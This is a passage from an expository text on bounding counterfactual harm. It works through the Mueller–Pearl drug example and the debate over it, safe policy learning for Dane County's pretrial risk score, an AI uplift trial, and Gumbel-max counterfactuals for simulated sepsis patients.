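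Between 0% and 5.2% of people completed the tasks because of the AI, meaning that they would complete them with it and fail without it. The share is at most 5.2%, the success rate with the AI, because everyone whose success depended on the AI must have succeeded with it. The lower bound is the success rate with the AI minus the rate without it, 5.2% − 6.6%, which is negative and so counts as zero.

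The range is narrow only because success was rare. On one individual task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, so the share whose success depended on the AI is between 0.135 and 0.447. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected far more people to complete the core set than did (40.4% with AI and 18.8% without), which would have given a range of 0.216 to 0.404.

The upper bound of 0.052 is calculated as if the observed rates were exact. With four successes among 77 people, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 1% to 13%, so the true upper bound could be as high as 0.13. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, study this margin of error, which an analyst needs to tell whether estimated bounds are tight. Sampling error could more than double the width of the bounds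 here, whereas in the French experiment the width came mostly from unobservable outcomes.

Sampling error also makes the comparison between the two groups inconclusive. People with AI completed the core set 0.79 times as often as the others, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

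More participants would reduce the sampling error but would not make the result apply to newer models. The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. If a newer model let 30% of novices finish, the upper bound would rise to 0.30, and nothing in the 2025 data rules that out. Finding out would require a new trial, although estimating the upper bound alone would require only the group with AI.

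## Two groups with the same trial result: the dispute over counterfactual harm in medicine

A trial usually gives only a range for the fraction of people harmed, as the French experiment did, and recruiting more people does not remove that range. In 2000 Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed that records of how people fare when they choose their own treatment can narrow it. They drew information from the confounding in these records, which tends to make trialists distrust them. A later proposal to choose treatments using both kinds of data started a dispute about whether doctors should consider the fraction harmed at all.

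### Men, women and a new drug

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) explain the method with an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results for men and women are almost identical. After the drug goes on sale, a survey finds that 70% of each sex take it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survived with the drug | 489 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 |
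| Trial: survived without it | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
| Survey: survived after choosing the drug | 378 of 1,400 | 980 of 1,400 |
| Survey: survived after avoiding it | 420 of 600 | 420 of 600 |

Women who chose the drug did much worse than women who avoided it, perhaps because many who chose it already had advanced disease. Mueller and Pearl conclude that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

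A simpler example of theirs shows why people's choices are informative. Suppose 10% of patients in a trial die, with or without the drug. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If a survey finds that everyone survives when free to choose, the drug must affect somebody, because otherwise choosing could not lower the death rate. If instead everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug saves nobody, because a person it saves would survive with it and die without it.

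### From a range to a single number

Pearl calls the fraction saved, meaning the share of people who would survive with the drug and die without it, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, because the drug is both necessary and sufficient for their survival. He also defines probabilities of causation for people whose outcome is already known. Among people who took a treatment and had some outcome, the probability of necessity is the share who would not have had that outcome without the treatment. The court needed this probability in the PeptAid lawsuit. Among people with neither the treatment nor the outcome, the probability of sufficiency is the share who would have had the outcome if treated.

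Let p be the survival rate without the drug in the trial and q the rate with it. The trial alone gives

max(0, q − p) ≤ fraction saved ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

Two numbers from the survey can tighten this. Let r be the overall survival rate when people choose for themselves, and let s be the share of people who either took the drug and survived or avoided it and died. The Tian–Pearl bounds are then

lower bound = largest of 0, q − p, r − p and q − r

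upper bound = smallest of q, 1 − p, s and (q − p) + (1 − s)

The term r − p comes from comparing giving the drug to nobody with letting people choose. Only those who choose the drug are affected, so it must have saved any extra survivors. The term q − r comes from comparing free choice with giving everyone the drug, which affects only those who avoided it. The upper limit s holds because anyone the drug saves must either have taken it and survived or have avoided it and died.

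The last term uses an identity. The average effect, q − p, is the fraction saved minus the fraction harmed, so

fraction harmed = fraction saved − (q − p)

Anyone harmed must have either taken the drug and died, or avoided it and survived, so the fraction harmed is at most 1 − s. Adding the average effect to this bound gives the upper limit on the fraction saved.

For women, r is 0.399 and s is 0.279. For men, r is 0.70 and s is 0.58.

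| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit q − p | 0.279 | 0.28 |
| Lower limit r − p | 0.189 | 0.49 |
| Lower limit q − r | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Upper limit q | 0.489 | 0.49 |
| Upper limit 1 − p | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Upper limit s | 0.279 | 0.58 |
| Upper limit (q − p) + (1 − s) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Fraction saved** | **0.279** | **0.49** |
| **Fraction harmed** | **0** | **0.21** |

The trial alone bounds the fraction harmed between 0 and 0.21 for both sexes. Adding the survey narrows the fraction saved to a single value, which is the trial's lower bound for women and its upper bound for men.

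If a drug harms nobody, the survival rate under free choice must lie between the two trial rates. The men's rate of 70% is above the higher trial rate of 49%, so the drug must harm some men. The women's rate of 40% is between the two trial rates, but this does not prove that the drug harms no women.

### How far to trust the example

The calculation assumes that the trial and the survey describe the same population, and that a person's outcome depends only on whether they take the drug. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on these assumptions. Taking part in a trial changes patients' expectations, and trials select patients by strict health criteria. If the men in the trial were sicker than the men in the survey, that difference alone could produce the 21-point gap between 49% and 70%, even if the drug killed nobody.

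The survey and trial figures are also only just consistent with each other, like those in the PeptAid lawsuit. In the survey, 21% of all men avoided the drug and survived, so at least 21% of men would survive without it. The trial put that share at exactly 21%, and if it had been 20%, no population could have fitted both sources. The same is true of the women's figures. In the journal version, Mueller and Pearl call the example "an extreme case concocted" to explain how the bounds narrow, and say that data will not generally give a single answer.

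With 1,000 patients in each arm, the trial rates have margins of error of up to about three points. If the true rates for women were 46% with the drug and 23.5% without it, the drug could harm up to 5% of them. If the true rates for men were 52% and 23.5%, the drug would harm between 18% and 23.5% of them. So if the two populations are the same, the finding of harm among men is fairly secure, but the finding of no harm among women is not.

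### Deciding on outcome rates alone

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the proposal "dangerously misguided". They hold that a doctor needs to know only how likely each outcome is under each treatment for patients like hers. On this view, if all she knows is that the patient is a man, she should give him the drug, because men have a 49% chance of survival with it and 21% without it.

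Suppose, though, that she considers a death caused by the drug w times as bad as a death it could have prevented. The value of treating is then

fraction saved − w × fraction harmed = (q − p) − (w − 1) × fraction harmed

If w is 1, the value depends only on the trial rates and not on the fraction harmed. If w is 3, the value for men is 0.28 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the doctor withholds the drug and men's survival falls from 49% to 21%.

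Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the more general point that when the outcome is death, policies that give harm this extra weight will usually let more people die. They describe an alternative, interventionist definition, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers the expected outcome among patients with the same relevant characteristics. They argue that this definition can fit medical practice better. When two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard of care, even though some of her patients would have done better on the other.

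Sarvet and Stensrud's other main objection is that nobody can check whether a treatment harmed a particular patient, except in extreme cases where the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it was certain. A health ministry can therefore compare two policies by counting deaths, but not by counting the people each one harmed. Sarvet and Stensrud think patients may believe in unobservable types, but object to regulators imposing that belief on everyone.

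This objection has less force against bounds than against single numbers. Nobody can identify the men whom the drug would kill, but if both sources are sound, outcome rates alone show that such men exist, because survival drops from 70% under free choice to 49% under universal treatment.

### What patients want is a characteristic too

Mueller and Pearl found the harm to men by adding survey data, but compared their result with an analysis of the trial data alone. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, repeat the comparison using the same data for both analyses. They treat the drug a patient would choose as a characteristic like age. The trial does not record this choice, but we can work out its role by subtraction.

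In the survey, 21% of all men avoided the drug and survived. According to the trial, 21% of all men would survive if none took the drug. The men who avoid the drug account for that whole 21%, so none of the men who choose it would survive without it. Similarly, 49% of all men in the survey chose the drug and survived, which equals the trial's survival rate with the drug, so none of the men who avoid it would survive if they took it. The same reasoning applies to women.

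| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who want the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who do not | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who want the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who do not | 30% | 100% | 70% |

A doctor who considers only these rates would give the drug to every woman and to the men who want it. Then 70% of men would survive, which is the rate Mueller and Pearl hope to reach by finding a medical marker for men whom the drug would kill. In their example, men already reach that rate by choosing for themselves. When women choose for themselves, 40% survive, compared with 49% if they all take the drug.

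Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree about whether the data show harm. If a treatment lowers the survival rate among those who want it or among those who don't, the trial and survey together show that it harms somebody; otherwise they don't. Sarvet and Stensrud also report a result from Dawid and Senn that explains why the range narrowed to a single value, which happens only if, in each of these groups, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. The men in the example would have to be implausibly good at avoiding whichever option was sure to kill them.

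This answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect the danger to men. But the theorem concerns whether the lower bound on harm is above zero, and a guarantee depends on the upper bound. Suppose a drug raises survival from 40% to 60% in every identifiable group. Neither approach would detect harm, yet the drug could be killing people who would have lived without it, up to 40% of all patients. Someone who wants to limit counterfactual harm would need to know this figure, but someone who considers only survival rates would not.

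Intentions can also change. In the story, side effects and rumours of unexpected deaths may have put men off the drug. If a doctor tells a reluctant man that the drug suits men who want it, he may start to want it, and the survey results would no longer apply to people like him.

### Pearl's replies

Mueller and Pearl answer that patients can reasonably care about more than their chance of survival. Suppose the drug that leaves the death rate at 10% also relieves pain. If it affects nobody's survival, everyone would take it. If it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, people in mild pain may refuse it, while people in terrible pain may accept the risk. In both cases a patient's chance of dying is 10% whether or not she takes the drug, so someone who considers only outcome rates would see no reason to refuse. A patient who refuses must think it worse to die from the drug than from the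 disease, and no one can use data to show that this preference is mistaken.

They also suggest that a patient whose relative recovered on the drug might believe she is safe from its dangers. This argument is weaker because it is about her own chance of survival, which she could revise without considering what would have happened to anyone else.

Their best argument is that researchers would have a reason to look for the cause if they knew that the drug kills a fifth of men, which a trial's average gain of 28 points doesn't show. The number of patients doctors need to treat to prevent one death also leaves this out. It is calculated as 1 divided by the average effect, or 3.6 for these men. But if the drug saves 49% of them, it prevents one death for about every two men treated. The usual figure is higher because the average effect subtracts the deaths the drug causes from those it prevents.

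The philosophical dispute dates back to at least 2000, when Dawid argued in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* that statisticians could study causes without counterfactuals. Pearl replied in a comment that there had been many well-meaning crusades against metaphysics in statistics. The Royal Statistical Society, for example, resolved in 1834 to publish only facts and exclude all opinions, then dropped the rule in 1858. In a later exchange, Mueller and Pearl compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help mathematicians reach conclusions about real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud replied that mathematicians have often looked for proofs that avoid imaginary numbers, and that their own theorem similarly avoids counterfactuals in detecting harm.

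### Which preferences trial data can serve

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised a further objection in 2025, using Russian roulette. A player chooses between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose he values being saved by the safer gun only half as much as being saved by the other. If the two outcomes are independent, the safer gun spares him when the other would have killed him with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, and kills him when the other would have spared him with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Half of 1/7 is 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so he picks the more dangerous gun.

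Koch, Imai and Strzalecki defend such preferences in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of about 14% of defendants and cause the rearrest of about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues argue that statisticians should not tell decision makers what to value.

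They also prove that these preferences can be coherent. The standard von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of rational choice require, among other things, that preferences never run in a circle. Preferences that give extra weight to harm can violate the axioms if we describe each option only by its actual outcomes, but they satisfy the axioms if we describe each option by all its potential outcomes together.

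The preferences can be coherent and still be unusable, because the data may not determine the expected value of each option. Koch and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that a trial always determines the expected value if and only if the preference is additive, meaning that the value is the sum of a separate score for each potential outcome. A person with such a preference may care about what would have happened under the other treatment, but not about how the two outcomes are paired within individuals. In the drug example, the preference is additive only if w is 1.

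When there are only two options, every additive preference leads to the same choice as some ordinary preference about actual outcomes. So when a doctor chooses between drug and no drug, either her concern about harm never changes her decision, or she needs to know something that a trial does not generally reveal. With three or more options, additive preferences can lead to choices that no ordinary preference would.

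If the preference is not additive, the doctor can still use bounds. From the trial alone, with w at 3, the value of giving the drug to men lies between −0.14 and 0.28. Neither option is better in every population that fits the trial, so she cannot choose from the bounds alone without a rule for deciding under uncertainty. If she judges each option by its lowest possible gain over no treatment, she withholds the drug, because giving it could lose 0.14. If she minimises her largest possible regret, she gives it, because withholding it could cost 0.28. Sarvet and Stensrud object that picking a rule is another subjective decision, which people who use only outcome rates avoid. However, she does not need a rule if w is below about 2.3, because giving the drug is then better across the entire range.

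More treatments often make this harder, and comparing them in pairs can produce the cycles described earlier. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* gives an invented tuberculosis example in which strong antibiotics do better than going untreated for at least half of patients, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half, and going untreated does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. These proportions are lower bounds, so the cycle appears however outcomes are paired. Koch and colleagues answer that a doctor should give each option a single score and compare all three at once. That removes the cycle, but her ranking of two options may then depend on which others are available.

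### Promising that "no one is made worse off"

Under the counterfactual definition, this promise means that the fraction harmed is zero. A trial alone can prove that only if nobody survives without the drug or everybody survives with it. Survey data allow other proofs, but those proofs require exact equalities like the one in the women's figures, which a small sampling error would break. A manufacturer could more honestly promise a limit, such as harm to at most 5% of women, and list the assumptions that connect the trial to the survey.

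Under the interventionist definition, the promise means that the drug does not lower the survival rate in any listed group. Regulators can check this with a large enough trial, without knowing how the same patient would fare both with and without the drug. But the promise would permit a drug that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, as long as no listed characteristic distinguishes them. Whether the promise holds also depends on which characteristics are listed. The promise holds for men as a whole but fails for the 30% who don't want the drug, so the manufacturer would have to withdraw it once someone added that characteristic.

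Both versions also need a default action, as the definition in *Counterfactual Harm* requires, and a precise description of what the manufacturer or doctor will do. Compared with a default of no drug, giving the drug to all men would kill 21% of them. Selling it only to men who want it would raise men's survival from 21% to 70% and harm none of them, because the men who want it would all die without it.

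## A risk score for pretrial release in Wisconsin: changing an algorithm without doing worse

A guarantee of no harm needs a default for comparison, and a rule the government already uses is an obvious choice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* whether Dane County, Wisconsin, could change the risk score it gives to judges and still be confident of doing no worse than with the existing one.

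### The score and the experiment

At an arrestee's first hearing, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for age, current charges and criminal record. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags anyone with at least 4 points on a separate scale for violent crime. A fixed formula recommends cash bail for everyone with the flag. For most other arrestees, it recommends a signature bond if both ratings are below 5.

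In a randomised trial, one judge saw the PSA in 948 of 1,891 first-arrest cases and decided the rest without it. Across all cases, 18% of arrestees missed a court date, 25% committed a new crime and 5% committed a new violent crime.

### Why the records cannot test a new rule

The trial randomised whether the judge saw the score, but not the score itself. Everyone with 4 points had the flag and nobody with 3 points did. Suppose the county wants to flag only people with 6 points. The records show how people with 4 or 5 points behave when the judge sees a flag and when the judge sees no PSA at all. They don't show how these people behave when the judge sees a PSA without a flag, and more cases under the same rule would not help.

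This is almost the reverse of the problem in Utah, where judges gave different sentences to similar offenders, but perhaps for reasons that nobody recorded. The PSA's formula is public, so the basis for its recommendations is known, but it always gives the same recommendation to people with the same points. Standard methods for evaluating a new rule divide by the probability that the old rule would have made the same recommendation as the new one, and here that probability is often zero.

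### Choosing the rule with the best worst case

To compare rules, the county has to put a price on their results. Ben-Michael and colleagues count each flag as a cost of 1 and each new violent crime as a cost of u, and try many values of u. The average value of a new rule then has two parts:

value of new rule = part from cases where it agrees with the old rule + part from cases where it differs

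The records give the part from cases where the rules agree. If the county raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, the other part comes entirely from people with 4 or 5 points.

To bound that part, they use the control group to estimate how much showing the PSA changes the rate of violent crime at each number of points. They assume that this effect cannot change too sharply from one number of points to the next (a Lipschitz condition). The largest estimated change between neighbouring numbers was 1.6 percentage points among people without the flag and 43.3 among people with it. The analyst multiplies both figures by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, the effect for people without the flag can change by at most 4.8 percentage points per step, so the effect at 5 points is within 9.6 percentage points of the effect at 3 points.

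For flagged people, the same factor allows a change of 130 percentage points per step, which is hardly a limit. The data can therefore support removing flags, but they give almost no information about what would happen if the county flagged more people. As with the limits on hidden causes of lung cancer, the data cannot confirm that the safety factor is large enough.

For each candidate rule, the method finds the lowest value consistent with the data and the assumed limits, then selects the rule whose lowest value is highest. The old rule's value is known apart from sampling error, so a new rule can replace it only if the new rule's lowest value is at least as high. To allow for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues replace the estimated effects with 80% confidence intervals that hold for every number of points at once, and include those intervals in the search for the lowest value.

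### The exact guarantee

Suppose the old rule is among the candidates and the true effects obey the assumed limits. Then, with probability at least 1 − α − δ,

value of old rule − value of new rule ≤ 6C(K − 1) × [R + 2√(log((K − 1)/δ) / n)]

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of possible recommendations, which is 2 for the flag. C is the largest value, positive or negative, a single case can have. R measures how easily the candidate rules can fit random noise. α is 0.2 because the intervals are 80% intervals, and δ is another error probability that the analyst chooses.

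If δ is 0.05, the guarantee holds with at least 75% probability. With 1,891 cases, the permitted shortfall is 0.48u per arrestee even if R is zero. That is equivalent to 48 violent crimes per 100 arrestees, in a county where 5 in 100 commit one. Reducing it to one crime per 100 would take more than four million cases. Formulas like this are usually far too pessimistic, so the real risk is probably much smaller, but the theorem gives the county little protection at this sample size. It does establish that the permitted shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows, provided R does too.

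The guarantee covers the average result for arrestees like those in the study, so some of them could still do worse under the new rule. It also depends on the policymaker's choice of u. A defendant who thinks a flag does more harm than the policymaker does, or a shopkeeper who thinks the same about a crime, might consider the new rule worse than the old one.

### Which parts of the score could change

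If a violent crime is at most 7 times as bad as a flag, the data support raising the threshold from 4 points to 6, even with a safety factor of 10. This would remove 95% of the flags. With a safety factor of 3, the method keeps the threshold at 4 if a violent crime is at least 13 times as bad as a flag.

The change is so large because showing the PSA had no meaningful effect on violent crime except among people with 6 points. Showing it raised the judge's use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points for people with more than 4 points, but violent crime among those with 5 points did not fall enough to justify the increase.

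Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for new weights on the risk factors behind the flag. For intermediate values of u, the rule with the best worst case gives less weight to a violent current charge and to earlier violent convictions. This result assumes that each risk factor changes the PSA's effect by a fixed amount, whatever other factors are present. Their tests found some evidence against that assumption, so the finding about the new threshold is more reliable.

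The data did not support changing any other part of the PSA. The ratings for missed court dates and new crimes have six levels each, and an analyst would need to see all six among people who share a given risk factor. The recommendation of bond or cash bail has only two levels, but the formula recommended cash bail in just three cases where the person had a new-crime rating of 3.

A survey by Stevenson and Mayson can help set a realistic value of u, the harm of a crime relative to the harm of a flag. Half of respondents thought being assaulted was as bad as somewhere between five days and six months in jail. That makes an assault between a sixth as bad and six times as bad as a month in jail, and any ratio in that range would justify changing the flag. But a flag does not always lead to jail, so u should probably be higher. When Ben-Michael and colleagues assigned the harm to the judge's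 bail decision instead of the flag, the results became too uncertain to support any change.

### Judge alone, judge with the score, score alone

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same trial to ask whether the county should use the PSA at all. They call a decision wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or sets cash bail for someone who would not have offended if released.

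The trial shows how the PSA changes the number of needless cash bail decisions, although nobody can count those decisions because the people concerned were not released on a signature bond. Random assignment means that the two groups contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If providing the PSA lowers the share of arrestees who are released on a signature bond and behave well by 2 percentage points, it must raise the share who get cash bail but would have behaved well by the same amount. The difference in error rates between the judge with and without the PSA is therefore a single number, even though neither error rate is known. The estimated differences were small, and none was statistically significant.

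The PSA did not make the decision alone for any arrestee, so comparing it with the judge gives only bounds. The table shows how often the PSA's recommendation matched the judge's decision.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommends bond | PSA recommends bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the PSA: bond | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Without the PSA: bail | 9.4% | 15.8% |
| With the PSA: bond | 57.3% | 17.1% |
| With the PSA: bail | 7.4% | 18.2% |

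The bounds can be roughly calculated by hand. In 20.7% of cases, the judge, deciding without the PSA, released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, so we know whether that person committed a violent crime. If 5% of them did, the same rate as in the whole study, the PSA was right about those people and wrong about the other 95%, a net 18.6 percentage points more errors than the judge. In another 9.4% of cases, the judge set bail for someone the PSA would have released. The gap shrinks by 9.4 points if none of these people would have committed a violent crime, and grows by 9.4 if all of them would have. The PSA alone would therefore make between 9 and 28 percentage points more errors than the judge.

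The width of the range is twice the share of cases whose outcome is missing. Judges who saw the PSA overruled it in this direction in only 7.4% of cases. Because random assignment determined which cases had the PSA shown, the analyst can use that group to narrow the range to about 15 percentage points. Personal characteristics can narrow it further. The published analysis finds that the PSA alone makes significantly more errors about violent crime than the judge does, and that it would more often set bail needlessly.

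The preferred option also depends on how bad needless bail is. The judge does better than the PSA alone if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who misses court. Below those ratios, the data do not show which is better, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model, it too recommended needless bail more often than the judge did, though newer models might not.

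These are interim results from one judge and about 40% of the trial's cases. They agree with a wider review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, which found that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The definition of an error also treats cash bail as the correct decision for someone who would offend with or without it, even though bail prevents nothing in that case. Counting only preventable crimes would require knowing both potential outcomes for each person.

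### Three ways to decide with a range

When each rule's value is known only as a range, an analyst can choose the rule with the best worst case. Another option is to minimise regret, the gap in value between the chosen rule and the best rule. An analyst can also rank two rules only if one is better under every model that fits the data, as in the comparison between the judge and the PSA.

In this invented example, the figures are net benefits per 1,000 arrestees compared with the old rule, and any combination of values within the ranges is possible.

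| Rule | Range of values | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Small change | 1 to 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Large change | −2 to 12 | −2 | 5 |

The small change has the best worst case, but the large change has the smallest maximum regret. It falls short of the best option by at most 5, when it is worth −2 and the small change is worth 3. Someone who refuses to rank options with overlapping ranges can reject the old rule, since the small change always beats it, but cannot choose between the two changes.

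If the small change were not available, the worst-case approach would keep the old rule, while minimising regret would still select the large change. Both approaches would use the same data, so a county has to choose between them by deciding which mistake it most wants to avoid. If it has promised to do no worse than before, it can be sure of keeping that promise only with the worst-case approach.

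Even when options are left unranked, somebody has to decide each case. *Policy Learning with Abstention* develops rules that can decline to recommend an option when several near-optimal policies disagree. A judge could then decide those cases unaided.

### When hidden reasons shaped the old decisions

Doctors may choose treatments for reasons that hospital records omit, a problem that the PSA avoids. Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, look for a treatment policy guaranteed to do at least as well as the doctors' current choices. The records show the average result of those choices directly, so only the new policy's average result needs a bound.

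They narrow the bound by adding trials, even if no single trial recorded all the characteristics the new policy would use. In their numerical example, treatment would work for everyone in a group defined by two characteristics, which contains 81% of patients. How much of this can an analyst prove?

- The records show that half of this group had the treatment, and that it worked for all of them. This proves that at least 40.5% of patients are in the group and would do well if treated.
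- A trial that recorded only the first characteristic shows that 81% of patients share it and do well if treated. Some of them could be outside the group because they differ on the second characteristic. But the records leave room for only 4.5% of patients like that, so the lower bound rises to 76.5%.
- A trial that recorded only the second characteristic raises it to 80.5%.

Either trial alone would give a lower bound of zero. Joshi and colleagues prove that combining all three sources never gives a worse bound than the records alone. This makes it easier to replace the doctors' choices, because less has to be assumed in a new policy's favor. The proof assumes that the trials and the records describe the same population, which was also a weak point of the drug example with men and women.

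Without trials, an analyst can assume a limit on hidden confounding. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with Tan's marginal sensitivity model, and distinguishes a policy's worst-case result from its worst-case improvement over a baseline. Both measures lead to the same choice when the baseline's result is known. When it isn't, worst-case improvement is the better measure for guaranteeing that a new policy does no worse, because a hidden factor that makes the new policy look bad may also affect the baseline.

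### No worse on average, or no harm to individuals

All these guarantees concern averages. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) formalises a stricter requirement on harm to individuals, not just on the average result in each subgroup.

Suppose a new rule raises the share of arrestees who stay out of trouble from 90% to 93% in every group. The rule could still harm up to 7% of arrestees, according to the formula from the product experiment. A county that wants to be sure of harming at most 5% would therefore have to reject the improvement.

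A county could instead give harm extra weight, like the doctor in the drug example. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) includes an example that counts a gain as 0.8 and a loss as 1. With those weights, the county should adopt the new rule whichever model is true, because the average gain of 3 points is more than a quarter of the largest possible fraction harmed. Giving harm more weight strengthens the case against adopting the rule.

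The no-harm requirement can also be more lenient than an ordinary safety rule. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker apply it to machines that learn to control themselves through rewards and penalties. Such a machine may start out unable to avoid breaking a safety limit, like a car already skidding towards a barrier, and it is then unclear how much to penalise it. They limit the harm the machine does compared with a default safe policy, so a crash that would also have happened under that policy need not count against the machine.

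### Does this protect whatever rule came first?

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method is strongly biased towards the status quo. A rule that officials adopted years ago without any evidence stays in place until someone can show that a replacement is no worse under every model considered. If the best rule differs from the old one in cases where the data are uninformative, even unlimited data from the old rule may not reveal the best rule. Meanwhile, unnecessary flags harm the people who receive them.

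The bias toward the status quo can be overcome. In Utah, judging each option by its worst case would always have preserved the existing system, because the bounds used no assumptions about how offenders respond. But in Dane County, assuming a limit on how sharply effects can vary was enough to justify removing 95% of the flags. A county that finds the method too conservative can argue for a tighter limit or accept a lower confidence level, as long as it reports which it chose.

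It should also report why each part of the old rule was kept. The two six-level ratings stayed the same because the data contained almost no information about alternatives, so keeping them is not evidence that they work. Ben-Michael and colleagues publish a measure of the uncertainty remaining for each part of the PSA, and it is close to its maximum for these ratings.

A new version of the PSA could also be compared with having no score at all. The trial measured the judge's decisions without the PSA, and they were about as accurate as those made with it. The county could require any new version to do at least as well as both the old PSA and no PSA, so that it doesn't keep using an unhelpful score just because it is no worse than the old one.

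The most direct remedy is to collect the missing data. If the county randomly removed the flag for some people with 4 or 5 points, it would learn how they behave without it, and the range for that change would shrink to a single number, apart from sampling error. In the invented example without the small change, applying the large change to a random 86% of arrestees would also reduce the largest regret from 2 to 1.7. Randomising a recommendation may be unethical or impractical in some places, but Dane County had already randomised whether the judge saw any recommendation. With such data, methods like *SNPL* (2025) can search many candidate policies and give probabilistic guarantees on several outcomes at once, each relative to the baseline.

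## Simulated sepsis patients: what another sequence of decisions would have done

The judge in Wisconsin made one decision per arrestee, but doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may change the treatment many times, and each decision affects the next. When a patient dies, her family may want to know whether different decisions would have saved her. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that the same question arises in malpractice law, where a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake. They also ask whether patients who survived under their doctors would have died if they had been given the treatments recommended by software.

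### Treatment as a series of random steps

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step, the system is in some state and someone chooses an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step also yields a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Oberst and Sontag used a simulator of sepsis patients in which a patient's state consists of her heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, each in a broad category such as low, normal or high. At each step, the doctor can switch each of three treatments on or off, which gives eight possible actions.

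Suppose a simulated patient dies after a sequence of treatments. The transition probabilities are enough to predict how a new patient would fare under a different sequence, but not how this patient would have fared, because whatever made her respond badly at each step would still have been there.

Oberst and Sontag show the difficulty with a single step that has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the other action |
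|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A computer can simulate this by giving each outcome a range between 0 and 1 whose length equals its probability, then drawing a random number. Suppose the ranges run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the patient had outcome 2. Her number was then between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action that range belongs to outcome 3, so this program implies that she would certainly have had outcome 3. A program that uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3 implies that she would certainly have had outcome 4. Both programs reproduce every probability in the table, so we could not tell them apart with any amount of data.

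### One answer from an assumed mechanism

Oberst and Sontag get a single answer by assuming a particular mechanism, the Gumbel-max model:

next state = the state s with the highest value of log P(s) + G(s)

P(s) is the probability of next state s given the current state and action. G(s) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, drawn separately for each state. With this distribution, the model selects each state with probability exactly P(s), so it can reproduce any set of transition probabilities.

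To find out what another action would have done, the software draws many sets of random numbers that would have produced the recorded state. It then reuses these numbers with the other action's probabilities and counts how often each state results.

Oberst and Sontag meant this as a way to choose cases for doctors to review. The software picks out the patients whose outcomes its own policy would have changed most, and a doctor then checks whether the prediction is believable. In their sepsis simulation, the method exposed dangerous assumptions behind a policy that standard evaluation had rated too highly. A wrong counterfactual does limited damage here because a doctor looks at the chart before anyone acts on the prediction.

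A guarantee needs more, and there is no reason to think that patients' outcomes arise from adding Gumbel noise to log-probabilities. Checking the model against average results doesn't help either, because every compatible model gives a policy's true average when its counterfactual results are averaged over many recorded patients. Gumbel-max passed this test in a later simulation, as any other compatible model would have.

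### Bounds across every compatible model

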